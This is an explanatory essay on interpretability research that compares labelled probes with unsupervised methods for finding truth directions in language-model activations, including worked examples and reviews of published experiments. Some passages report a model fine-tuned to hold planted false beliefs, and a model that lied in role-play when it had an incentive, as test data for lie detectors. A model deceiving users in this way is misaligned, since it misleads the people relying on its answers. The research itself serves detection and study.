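# Finding truth-related information in language-model activations: unsupervised features compared with directions learned from labels

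## Activations, directions and the places where labels enter

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. As it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which carry information about the sentence that never appears in the output. Some of this information concerns truth. For example, a weighted sum of the activations is usually enough for researchers to tell which of the sentences "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Japan" is true.

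There are two main ways to find the weights. The first starts from statements that people have labeled true or false. Marks and Tegmark (2023) did this in *The Geometry of Truth*, using simple sentences about cities, numbers and Spanish words. The second looks for structure in the activations without using labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) argued for this approach in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* because people cannot always label statements correctly. Human raters miss errors, and will probably miss more as models take on harder tasks. However, methods without labels often recover less. How much less depends heavily on the method, since researchers use "without labels" to describe quite different procedures.

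### From a sentence to a score

A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer reads a running vector for that token, called the residual stream, and adds to it. An activation is the value of this vector at one layer for one token. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as its main model, which has 32 layers and 4,096 entries in each activation.

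A direction is a vector of length one in the same space as the activations. Projecting an activation onto it means multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the results, which gives a single score. With two entries instead of 4,096, the activation (2, 1) and the direction (0.8, 0.6) give 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2. A truth direction is one whose score separates true statements from false ones, whether or not the model uses it.

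A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns such a direction from labelled examples. Poulis and colleagues use the form

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)),

where h is the activation, μ is the average activation over the training set, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights w until the outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Dividing w by its length gives the direction.

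The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. A value near 0 means the direction separates the two groups almost perfectly but points the wrong way.

The choice of token can affect how methods with and without labels compare. A token's activation can reflect only that token and the ones before it, so researchers usually read the last token, where the model has processed the whole sentence. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, ends every sentence with a period, so that "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." end in the same token. Without the period, the last token is the word that differs. The average AUROC gap between a labelled probe and a single direction estimated without labels then fell from 0.094 to 0.016, probably because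 the unlabelled direction was picking up which word came last rather than whether the sentence was true.

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. The weak version covers only some features, while the strong version covers all. The strong version faces counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that claims of linear representation are well defined only relative to a particular model, layer, feature definition and dataset.

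Their survey describes a small model trained on game records from the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stones" and "your stones" reached 99%. The activations had encoded the board position, but the researchers had first looked for the wrong property.

The vector that reads a feature from an activation can also differ from the vector that stores it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, model an activation as a sum of storage vectors, one per feature, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present. The two vectors can differ because a good reading vector has to respond to its own feature while staying nearly at right angles to the storage vectors of all the others. A probe can therefore separate true from false very well without finding the vector the model uses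 to store truth, if there is one.

### Four properties called truthfulness

The Othello lesson applies to truth, because people use the word "truthfulness" for at least four properties.

1. The statement is true. This is a fact about the world, and it is what a true/false label records.
2. The model treats the statement as true: it builds on the statement in other tasks and keeps to it under challenge.
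3. The model's own answer is correct. This concerns text that the model produces, where the first two concern a statement that it may only have read.
4. The model outputs what it treats as true.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call an answer "truthful" if it is correct and "honest" if it reports the system's own best guess. An honest answer can therefore be wrong if the system is mistaken about the world.

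Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents per false claim, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text. One claim was that cakes typically bake at 450 °F (the usual figure is 350 °F). Models trained this way generally used the planted claims in other tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and defended them through several rounds of debate, though this did not hold for some of the most absurd claims. So the statement about cakes is false, but the model treats it as true. When asked about oven temperature, the model gives an incorrect answer that matches what it treats as true.

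Role-play does nearly the reverse. It changes a model's output but, as far as the tests below can tell, mostly leaves what the model treats as true unchanged. A model that normally states that the Earth orbits the Sun will deny it when playing Aristotle. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character exchanges per persona. Scores for false claims that the persona would have accepted rose by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. When challenged, the model stood by such claims about 14% of the time.

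A probe's training labels record whether statements are true. For ordinary facts that the model has learned well, the true statements are also the ones the model treats as true, so training cannot distinguish the two properties. Slocum and colleagues separated the two by planting falsehoods in models. Their probes classed most of the planted claims as true and the facts they had displaced as false, which suggests that the probes had been tracking what the model treats as true. This evidence is not conclusive, because persuasive prompts also flipped the probes' classifications, and the models often abandoned those prompted claims under pressure. A probe score is therefore evidence about what a model treats as true but cannot serve as the definition of it.

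Output correctness needs its own labels and experiments. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of conversational question answering, cites earlier work in which a model may encode the correct answer while generating a wrong one.

### Where labels enter

Suppose a researcher wants to find a truth direction without supervision and writes ten pairs of sentences about capitals, such as "Paris is the capital of France." and "Paris is the capital of Italy." Labels can enter at four points: when the researcher builds the dataset, estimates the direction, chooses its sign, layer or feature, and scores the result.

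Labels already enter at the first step, because writing the false half of a pair requires knowing which half is false. Vicidomini, whose procedure this example follows, concedes that no method starting from such pairs is unsupervised at the level of the data. Burns and colleagues need less knowledge here because they attach both answers to a yes-no question. One of the two resulting statements must be true, and the researcher doesn't need to know which. However, they also balance the labels in each of their datasets, which requires having labels.

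Estimating the direction can be free of them. For each pair, the researcher subtracts one activation from the other, which cancels the shared topic and sentence pattern and leaves ten difference vectors d₁ to d₁₀. The next step is to find the direction v that maximises

(d₁ · v)² + (d₂ · v)² + … + (d₁₀ · v)².

If someone swaps the true and false halves of the Cairo pair, its difference vector changes from d₂ to −d₂. Squaring removes the sign, so v stays the same, even if the halves are scrambled within all ten pairs. The method uses the difference between the two halves but no information about which one is true. The difference of means, which is the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones, does depend on that information. In this example it equals the average of the ten difference vectors, each taken as true minus false, so swapping a few pairs would distort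 it.

The researcher now has a direction but not its sign, since v and −v fit equally well. Choosing between them takes one bit of label information. Burns and colleagues report whichever of the two labellings gives the higher accuracy on the test set, though they also describe how one could in principle choose without labels. Choosing the sign this way inflates accuracy very little on a large test set, but the effect matters with only ten pairs. A direction that ranks each pair at random would get 5 of the ten right on average, and choosing the better sign raises that to about 6.2.

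The layer is a bigger choice. If each of 32 layers offered an independent coin-flip direction, the chance that at least one of them got nine or more pairs right, with the better sign, would be about one in two. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real chance is lower, but the effect survives in practice. Vicidomini measured it on 45 pairs by shuffling true and false within each pair and rerunning the whole procedure, layer scan included. The best layer still averaged an AUROC of 0.588, and one shuffle in twenty exceeded 0.664. (Vicidomini counts only the sign and the final evaluation as places where labels enter after the pairs are written. Picking the layer with the highest AUROC uses labels too, even on training data.)

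Choosing a layer by its score on labelled data can also lead to a bad choice. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative sentences about cities, and from layer 4 onward the probes separated true from false almost perfectly. Between layers 4 and 10, however, the same probes had an AUROC near 0 on the negated versions, so they ranked almost every true statement below the false ones. The problem went away in the middle layers, but a researcher who tested only affirmative sentences would have had no reason to prefer those layers.

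Labels can also enter through the choice of feature, which can use more label information than choosing the sign and the layer combined. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary; each entry is called a latent. Picking the best of 16,384 latents by its labelled score uses up to 14 bits of label information, compared with five for choosing one of 32 layers and one for choosing the sign. The chosen latent is therefore not fully unsupervised, even though the dictionary is.

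Scoring is the last step and always requires labels. Ten true and ten false statements make 100 true–false pairs, and each pair ranked in the wrong order lowers AUROC by 0.01. Labels used only for scoring don't change the direction, so they don't help the method, but they do determine which of the four properties counts as success.

A probe's score also needs a baseline. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) provides one by training classifiers on the wording of the statements alone, without activations. On most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, these classifiers do little better than chance. In one transfer test, from statements about cities and their negations to negated statements about Spanish words, the wording classifier scored 0.50, while the published probes scored 0.96 and 0.99 on two sizes of Llama-2. In another test, a wording classifier trained on "x is larger than y" scored 0.00 on "x is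 smaller than y", presumably because statements with a large first number tend to be true in the first set and false in the second. The published probe on the smaller model scored 0.07 on this test, so it may have relied on much the same cue. The probe on the larger model scored 0.55.

The researcher with the ten pairs has used labels at three of the four points but can still call the method unsupervised, because the word commonly refers only to the estimation step.

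### What the gap could mean

Even with all that help, the direction usually does worse than a probe trained on labels. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, Vicidomini reports an AUROC of 0.938 for the label-free direction and 0.989 for the probe on 45 pairs of common facts. On a mixture of more obscure facts and questions about popular misconceptions, the figures are 0.638 and 0.841. The gap is about four times as large on this harder, more varied material, though these results come from one researcher and one small model. Vicidomini attributes the gap to the probe's ability to combine directions. However, a linear probe also ends up with a single weighted sum, so part of the benefit of labels is a better choice of direction.

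Such gaps may arise because truth accounts for only a small part of how activations vary, and a method without labels returns whatever varies most. Alternatively, the labelled probe may have learned quirks of its dataset that correlate with truth. A third possibility, given the four meanings of truthfulness, is that the method without labels has found what the model treats as true, which counts as an error under the labels wherever the model is mistaken.

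The third possibility matters on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that models confidently assert wrong answers on it. Methods that read only the model's output score 0.44–0.64, and supervised probes score 0.80–0.94. Contrast-consistent search, the label-free method of Burns and colleagues, scores 0.54–0.85. It may have missed the information that the supervised probes found, or it may sometimes have found the model's mistaken view and lost points for it. We can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right, and the two have opposite implications for the method.

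Why do features found without labels recover less truth-related information than directions learned from labels, and what, if anything, does this imply about how the model represents truth? The answers depend on which "unsupervised features" are meant. A classifier that uses labels to combine many sparse-autoencoder latents performs almost as well as a probe on the raw activations, while a single latent picked without labels can perform much worse, though both may use latents from the same dictionary.

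## How labels produce a truth direction

Researchers mostly use three methods to turn labelled statements into a direction: difference of means, linear discriminant analysis and logistic regression. These can produce quite different directions from the same activations and labels, because each optimises something different. An unsupervised feature may therefore look poor beside one of these directions and fine beside another.

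### What each method optimises

Write μ⁺ for the average activation on the true training statements and μ⁻ for the average on the false ones. The difference of means is

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

This direction puts the average score of the true statements further above the average score of the false ones than any other direction does. It doesn't account for how widely the individual scores spread around those averages.

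Linear discriminant analysis, which goes back to a 1936 paper by the statistician R. A. Fisher, corrects for the scatter:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻).

Here Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, a table of how much each entry of the activation varies among statements with the same label, and which entries vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to combinations of entries that vary a lot for reasons other than truth. The resulting direction v maximises

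(v · (μ⁺ − μ⁻))² / (vᵀΣv),

which is the squared gap between the two average scores divided by the variance of the scores within each class. The correction needs a lot of data. An activation with 4,096 entries has about 8.4 million distinct variances and covariances, while Marks and Tegmark's dataset about cities has 1,496 statements. With fewer statements than entries, Σ has no inverse at all, so researchers have to simplify it or add a small constant along its diagonal.

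Logistic regression is the probe from the previous section, p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)). Training adjusts w to minimise the sum, over all training statements, of −log(probability given to the correct label). A true statement that gets a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to this sum, and one that gets 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes add the most. The sum does not measure whether w matches a feature that the model stores. If some direction separates the training statements perfectly, the sum keeps shrinking as the weights grow, and w turns towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between true and false statements.

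Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis find the same direction if there is unlimited data and the true and false activations form two Gaussian clouds of identical shape. The important difference is therefore between these two methods, which correct for scatter, and the difference of means, which does not.

### When the best classifier is not the feature

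A small example shows what the correction does. Suppose activations have two entries, and the model stores truth along the direction (1, 0), with strength +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. It also stores something unrelated, such as whether the statement mentions a European country, along (0.6, 0.8). This nuisance feature has strength 2, again with a plus or minus sign, and is independent of truth. The activation is the sum of the two, so there are four equally common cases:

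| Statement | Nuisance feature | Activation | Score on (1, 0) | Score on (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | + | (2.2, 1.6) | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| true | − | (−0.2, −1.6) | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| false | + | (0.2, 1.6) | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| false | − | (−2.2, −1.6) | −2.2 | −0.8 |

The true activations average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0). The difference of means is therefore (2, 0), which becomes (1, 0) when scaled to length one, exactly matching the truth feature. This direction still classifies poorly because the two features are not at right angles. The nuisance feature shifts the score by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 in either direction, while truth shifts it by only 1. With the cut-off at zero, two of the four cases are classified correctly, an accuracy of 50%, and the best cut-off raises this only to 75%. Three of the four true–false pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75.

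The direction (0.8, −0.6) is at right angles to the nuisance feature, so that feature no longer affects the score. Truth now contributes 0.8 instead of 1, but all four cases are classified correctly. Logistic regression converges to this direction, as does linear discriminant analysis once a little noise in the activations makes Σ invertible. The direction is about 37 degrees away from the one along which the model stores truth.

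In this example, the best direction for classifying statements as true or false differs from the direction that represents truth in the model, and which one a researcher should prefer depends on the purpose. For classifying more statements of the same kind, (0.8, −0.6) is clearly better, but using it to change what the model represents also changes the nuisance feature. Moving the average false activation along (0.8, −0.6) until its score matches that of the average true activation changes the truth feature by the full 2 and the nuisance feature by −1.2. Moving it along (1, 0) changes only the truth feature.

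The correction also depends on the dataset used to compute it. If a second dataset had a different nuisance feature, stored along (0.6, −0.8) with strength 1, then (1, 0) would classify every case correctly and the accuracy of (0.8, −0.6) would fall to 50%. Marks and Tegmark therefore apply the covariance correction when they test a probe on held-out statements from its own training set, and use the plain difference of means on every other dataset.

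The difference of means recovers the truth feature only if the nuisance feature is balanced across the labels. If 75% of the true statements and 25% of the false ones mentioned a European country, the difference of means would be about (0.89, 0.45), partway towards the nuisance feature. To avoid this problem in their city statements, Marks and Tegmark drew the wrong countries for the false statements in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true ones. This kept statements ending in "China", for instance, from being true unusually often.

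The direction in which the four activations vary most can be found without labels. It is about (0.70, 0.72), which is almost the nuisance feature, yet its AUROC is 0.75, the same as the truth feature's. AUROC is a coarse measure with only four cases, and real data would rarely produce an exact tie. Still, the example shows that a direction that is mostly something else can classify as well as the truth feature.

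### Marks and Tegmark's experiments

Researchers have no known truth feature in real activations to compare against, so they need indirect evidence that a direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark tested whether a direction found on one dataset works on others, and whether pushing activations along it changes the model's answers. They also introduced the difference of means as a truth probe, which they called mass-mean probing, though Li and colleagues had already used the same vector to shift models' outputs.

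Marks and Tegmark first had to decide which activations to read. They gave Llama-2 models two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", and then replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding one from a run in which the city was Toronto. If a replacement made the answer "TRUE" much more likely, the activation at that position mattered. In the 13-billion-parameter model, three groups of positions mattered: the name of the city, the last word of the statement and its full stop, and the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. They read their activations from the second group, which they took to hold the model's assessment of the whole statement.

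The transfer tests used probes trained on statements about cities or about numbers, with and without the matching opposites ("is not in" for "is in", "smaller" for "larger"), and tested on all the other datasets. Adding the opposites generally helped. On the 13B and 70B models, probes trained on both kinds of number comparison, whichever method was used to train them, exceeded 95% accuracy on statements about the meaning of Spanish words. Statements like "sixty-one is larger than fifty-four" and "the Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" are each true or false, and it's hard to see what else they have in common that a probe could use.

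The difference of means had no advantage in the transfer tests. Marks and Tegmark claimed in an earlier version of their paper that it generalised better than other techniques. In the later version, which covers three sizes of Llama-2, they claim only that it generalises about as well as the others on the larger models. On the 7B model, it did worse than logistic regression.

The case for the difference of means therefore rests on the interventions. Marks and Tegmark showed the model a false statement about a Spanish word, added the direction to the activations over the end of that statement, and measured how far the model's answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE. They ran the reverse experiment on true statements by subtracting the direction. A result of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements as true as confidently as it labels genuinely true ones. (Researchers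 can run the same kind of test on sparse-autoencoder latents.)

On the 13B model, with directions learned from the city statements, the difference of means scored 0.77 in the false-to-true test and logistic regression scored 0.13. Adding negated city statements to the training data raised these scores to 0.85 and 0.33. Across the two larger models, four truth training sets, and the false-to-true and true-to-false tests, the difference of means had the larger effect in 14 of 16 comparisons. All the probes had classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so their accuracy did not predict this difference.

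This fits the two-feature example, in which logistic regression finds a good reader and the difference of means finds the feature. But there are several reasons to be careful:

- The advantage is large on the 13B model and mostly small on the 70B model, where the first comparison above comes out at 0.58 against 0.55.

- Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it would raise the score of the average false statement to that of the average true one. Under this rule, a direction that points away from the difference of means gets a shorter push. In the two-feature example the lengths are 1.6 and 2, and with thousands of entries the disparity could be far greater. Some of logistic regression's weaker effect may come from the shorter push.

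- A direction that is poor at classifying truth can also have a large effect. Marks and Tegmark computed a difference of means between ordinary text that ended in a likely word and text that ended in an unlikely one. On the 13B model it scored 0.70 in the false-to-true test, not far behind the directions for truth. They suggest that this may be because truth and likelihood go together almost perfectly in the Spanish statements, which were the only statements they used for the interventions.

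- Better classification did not always bring a larger effect. Adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" ones made the probes more accurate on the Spanish statements. On the 13B model, however, it cut the false-to-true effect of the difference of means from 0.71 to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark leave this unexplained.

I therefore think the interventions are good evidence that the difference of means affects the model's answers, but weaker evidence that it is the direction along which the model stores truth.

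### Other models and question answering

Marks and Tegmark studied only one family of models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the results hold more widely, using eight models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. It compared four probes: difference of means, logistic regression, a support vector machine (which finds the separating line with the widest gap) and a small neural network.

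Researchers first checked whether a probe could create a truth direction by itself. They gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights, which removes everything it has learned, and trained probes on its activations for statements about classes of animals. The four AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58. With the trained weights, all four were 1.0. So on this topic, the probes depend on something the model acquired in training.

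Training may produce a truth direction because representing truth helps a model predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. Knowing whether the statements so far are true therefore helps to predict what comes next. The network memorised individual facts within a few steps, and only much later learned to separate true from false along a line, which improved its predictions. They also found support for the pattern in pretrained language models.

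Not every model does so consistently. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, counting a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six with the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B.

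Researchers disagree about why truth probes fail on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann found this failure in an earlier probe, a small neural network by Azaria and Mitchell. According to *Truth is Universal* (2024), they concluded that the probe had learned something that merely accompanied truth in its training data. Bao and colleagues attribute the failure to the language model instead. Their main evidence is that, from Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, results depended heavily on the choice of model and hardly at all on the choice of probe.

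Their argument is plausible, but the test is lenient, since an AUROC of 0.51 would count as a success. They also tested only one layer per model, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. Poulis and colleagues saw the same kind of transfer fail in early layers and work in the middle ones, so a failure at one layer of Llama-2-7B doesn't rule out a consistent direction at another. The two explanations are also compatible. A weaker model may represent truth less clearly than some feature that correlates with it, and a probe trained on affirmative statements will then pick up that feature.

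Bao and colleagues also tested probes on questions, which Marks and Tegmark had deliberately left out. They trained the probes on simple statements and applied them to Llama-3.1-8B on two benchmarks. For MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, they took 50 questions per subject and gave the probe one correct and one incorrect answer to each. For TriviaQA, which has trivia questions, they had the model write 20 answers per question and used the probe to judge them. They report that the probes transferred well and that users could rely on them to filter out answers that are probably wrong.

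The TriviaQA test checks whether a probe trained on the truth of statements also predicts the correctness of the model's own answers. If one direction works for both, it's less likely to be an artifact of how the training statements were written.

### Truth or wording

A linear probe can classify statements accurately without detecting truth. If it has more weights than training statements, it can almost always fit its training labels perfectly, even if those labels are random. Accuracy on new statements is more informative, but it can also come from a cue in the text that correlates with the labels.

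Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in 2019, called a control task. Their examples came from grammar. To test a probe for parts of speech, a researcher assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag, keeps that tag wherever the word appears, and trains the same type of probe to predict it. Because the tags are meaningless, the probe can only do well by learning which word got which tag. The gap between its accuracy on the real task and on the control task, which they called selectivity, indicates how much of the real score goes beyond such memorising. For truth, one could assign each country one of two labels at random and test the probe on new cities in the same countries. If the probe predicted these labels as well as it predicts truth, much of its accuracy on truth could also come from memorising.

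A control task randomises the labels but leaves the model unchanged, whereas the random-weights test of Bao and colleagues randomised the model's weights and kept the real labels. Neither test fully settles whether a probe relies on the wording of the statements. A probe may do badly on random labels and still predict the real ones from the wording, if they happen to follow from it.

The wording classifiers in *How High Is 0.6?* use only counts of words, pairs of words and short strings of letters, so a probe must outscore them to show that it detects more than wording. They score 0.99 and 0.97 on Marks and Tegmark's "larger than" and "smaller than" datasets, so a probe's score of 99% on held-out number comparisons is almost no evidence that it detects truth. They score 0.65 on the Spanish statements, though with a wide margin of error, and 0.46 on the city statements, where guessing gives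 0.50.

Transfer between datasets is a harder test for a wording classifier, because cues from one set of sentences rarely help with another. The table sets the two transfer tests from the previous section beside two others, with the accuracy of Marks and Tegmark's difference-of-means probes on two sizes of Llama-2:

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording floor | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
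| larger than + smaller than | Spanish words | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| cities + negated cities | negated Spanish words | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| cities | negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| larger than | smaller than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The probes score well above the floor on the first two transfers. From number comparisons to Spanish words, they gain 0.48 of the 0.51 between the floor and a perfect score. The first row is especially informative because wording alone is enough to predict the answers within each of its two training sets. The probe could have relied on the same cues as the wording classifier, but unlike that classifier, it learned something useful for Spanish.

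The other two transfers are much less convincing. Their floors are below 0.50 because the cues reverse between training and test. The negated city statements repeat every pair of city and country with "not" inserted and the label flipped, so a classifier that has memorised the pairs gets them wrong. Chance (0.50) is therefore a better standard than the floor, and only one of the four probe scores, 0.75 on the 13B model, is clearly above it. The 70B model does worse than the 13B model on negated cities and better on numbers, so size alone doesn't explain the pattern.

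The training data included statements together with their opposites in both successful transfers and in neither unsuccessful one. With opposites included, a large first number no longer predicts that a statement is true, so a linear probe must rely on a different feature. I suspect including opposites matters more for transfer than the choice between difference of means and logistic regression.

This baseline reflects only what these particular classifiers learned from word counts, and a better text classifier might raise it. It also misses cues that require knowledge of the world. For example, "Paris" and "France" often appear together, so a probe could be detecting how likely the sentence is as text, which the language model can estimate but a small word-count classifier cannot.

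Marks and Tegmark also tested whether likelihood could explain their results. In their affirmative statements about cities, truth correlates at 0.85 with the probability that Llama-2-70B assigns to the text. In the negated statements the correlation is −0.63, because the model still gives "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that tracks likelihood should therefore fail on negated statements. They trained likelihood probes on text with likely and unlikely endings, and these did worse than chance on datasets where truth and likelihood are negatively correlated. Likelihood is also hard to reconcile with the truth probes' successful transfer to negated statements about Spanish words, where the correlation is −0.89.

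None of these controls separates truth from what people commonly believe. Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, where truth and common belief almost always match, and they acknowledge that their probes could be detecting either one.

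## Why truth does not lie on a single direction

In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, probes transferred well when their training data included statements together with their opposites, and often failed otherwise. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explain why in *Truth is Universal*. In the activations they studied, true and false statements differ along two directions, and the difference along one reverses when a statement contains "not". Later work has found more directions, which vary with the layer, the task and the kind of falsehood. A researcher who compares a feature with "the truth direction" is therefore usually comparing it with one of several.

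### Affirmative and negated statements

Bürger and colleagues used six sets of affirmative statements, about cities, Spanish words, chemical symbols, classes of animals, inventors and assorted facts. They made a negated version of each set by inserting "not" into the statements. For their main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they read the activation of the final token at layer 12, the layer where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group.

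Let d_A be half the difference of means for the affirmative statements, which is the step from the centre of their activations to the average true one. Let d_N be the same for the negated statements. If truth had a single direction, d_A and d_N would point the same way. They don't, so it helps to split them into a shared part and a part that changes sign:

t_G = (d_A + d_N) / 2

t_P = (d_A − d_N) / 2

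The first vector, t_G, is the general truth direction. The second, t_P, is the polarity-sensitive truth direction. Both have a length as well as a direction, and the lengths will matter. Together they give an approximation for any statement's activation:

activation ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average activation for that topic and polarity, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. Bürger and colleagues fit t_G and t_P by least squares. This gives the two formulas above when the data contain equal numbers of each kind of statement.

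The product τp is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both sentences when Japan replaces France. So t_P reflects whether Paris is in the country named, regardless of the "not".

Four points in a plane are enough to show how a probe can go wrong. Suppose t_G is (1, 0), t_P is (0, 2) and μ is zero:

| Statement | Truth | Activation | Score with weights (1, 2) | Score with weights (1, 0) |
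|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | false | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | true | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | false | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

A difference of means computed from only the two affirmative statements has weights proportional to (1, 2). It separates those statements widely but ranks the two negated ones in the wrong order, so its AUROC is 1 on the affirmative statements and 0 on the negated ones. The first entry of the activation still separates true from false across all four statements.

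Whether the order reverses depends only on the two lengths. The score of the average negated true statement is

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²,

which is 1 − 4 = −3 in the example. If t_G were the longer vector, the probe would transfer to negated statements, and if the lengths were equal, it would do no better than chance. Adding negated statements to the training data solves the problem in every case. The two true points then average (1, 0) and the two false ones (−1, 0), so the difference of means points along t_G.

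The real activations behaved much like this. Bürger and colleagues estimated both vectors on all topics but one and tested them on the remaining topic. The AUROC along t_G was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements, while the AUROC along t_P was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. They found a similar plane in five other models, including Llama-2-13B and Gemma-2-27B.

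### How much the two directions cover

To test whether two directions are enough, Bürger and colleagues averaged the activations for true statements and for false statements separately within each dataset, which removes most variation unrelated to truth. They then looked for the directions in which these averages varied most. The first two accounted for more than 60% of the variance and almost coincided with t_G and t_P. They found no important third direction after adding German translations or statements joined by "and" or "or".

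In the raw activations, however, the same two directions account for only about 10% of the variance. The averaging step requires labels, so a method without labels has to start from the raw activations.

Two directions also don't capture everything that correlates with truth. After Bürger and colleagues removed both from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. So some features correlate with truth only within one topic. True and false comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", separate along t_G but not along t_P, which suggests that the model doesn't represent "smaller" as the negation of "larger".

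In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, a reader asked whether t_G is an elementary feature of the model or a combination of narrower features that happen to coincide on the test data. Bürger replied that he couldn't rule out a combination, since the paper covered only some of the possible changes in the data.

### A classifier that uses polarity

Bürger and colleagues turned their result into a classifier called TTPD, for Training of Truth and Polarity Direction. It has four steps:

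1. Estimate t_G from labelled affirmative and negated statements.
2. Train a logistic regression to tell affirmative statements from negated ones. This gives a polarity direction, which responds to the "not" itself and is separate from t_P.
3. Project each activation onto t_G and the polarity direction, which reduces it to two scores.
4. Train a logistic regression to predict truth from these two scores.

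The polarity score lets the classifier use slightly different cut-offs for affirmative and negated statements. TTPD ignores t_P altogether.

Bürger and colleagues tested it on topics left out of training and on lies the model wrote itself. For the second test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct played roles such as an estate agent selling a house, with and without a reason to lie about termites. One of the researchers sorted the 208 replies by hand, which left 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful answers.

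| Method | Accuracy on new topics | Accuracy on role-play replies |
|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Difference of means | 92.2% | 90.5% |
| Logistic regression | 94.6% | 79% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 84.8% | 73% |

Logistic regression does best on new topics and much worse on the replies, though its accuracy on the replies varied by about 8 points between training runs. The difference of means has accuracy close to TTPD's in both tests. This makes sense because, on balanced training data, the difference of means points almost exactly along t_G, so the two methods differ mainly in their cut-offs.

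TTPD and logistic regression made errors for different reasons. Lies and truthful replies separated almost perfectly along t_G, with an AUROC of about 1.00, so TTPD's errors came from a badly placed cut-off. Along the logistic regression direction, the AUROC was only about 0.86, so no cut-off could have separated them fully. Because accuracy depends on the cut-off, it can make a direction look worse than it is. In one of the city tests, TTPD misclassified about 200 statements, all of them false, although t_G ranked every true statement above every false one.

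In the reply test, the model mostly lied when it had an incentive to, so a classifier could be detecting the incentive rather than the lie. TTPD still classified 82% of honest replies correctly in scenarios with an incentive to lie, but there were only six such replies.

### From early layers to late ones

Bürger and colleagues examined one layer per model, while Poulis and colleagues measured t_G and t_P at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%. By layer 16, t_G accounted for more than t_P, whose share was shrinking. This change helps explain why Poulis and colleagues' probes for affirmative statements ranked negated statements backwards only in the early layers.

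These shares are roughly proportional to the squared lengths in the formula above, and the formula correctly predicts reversal at layer 7, near-chance transfer at layer 12, and successful transfer later. Bürger and colleagues found that an affirmative probe failed to separate negated statements at layer 12 of the closely related Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

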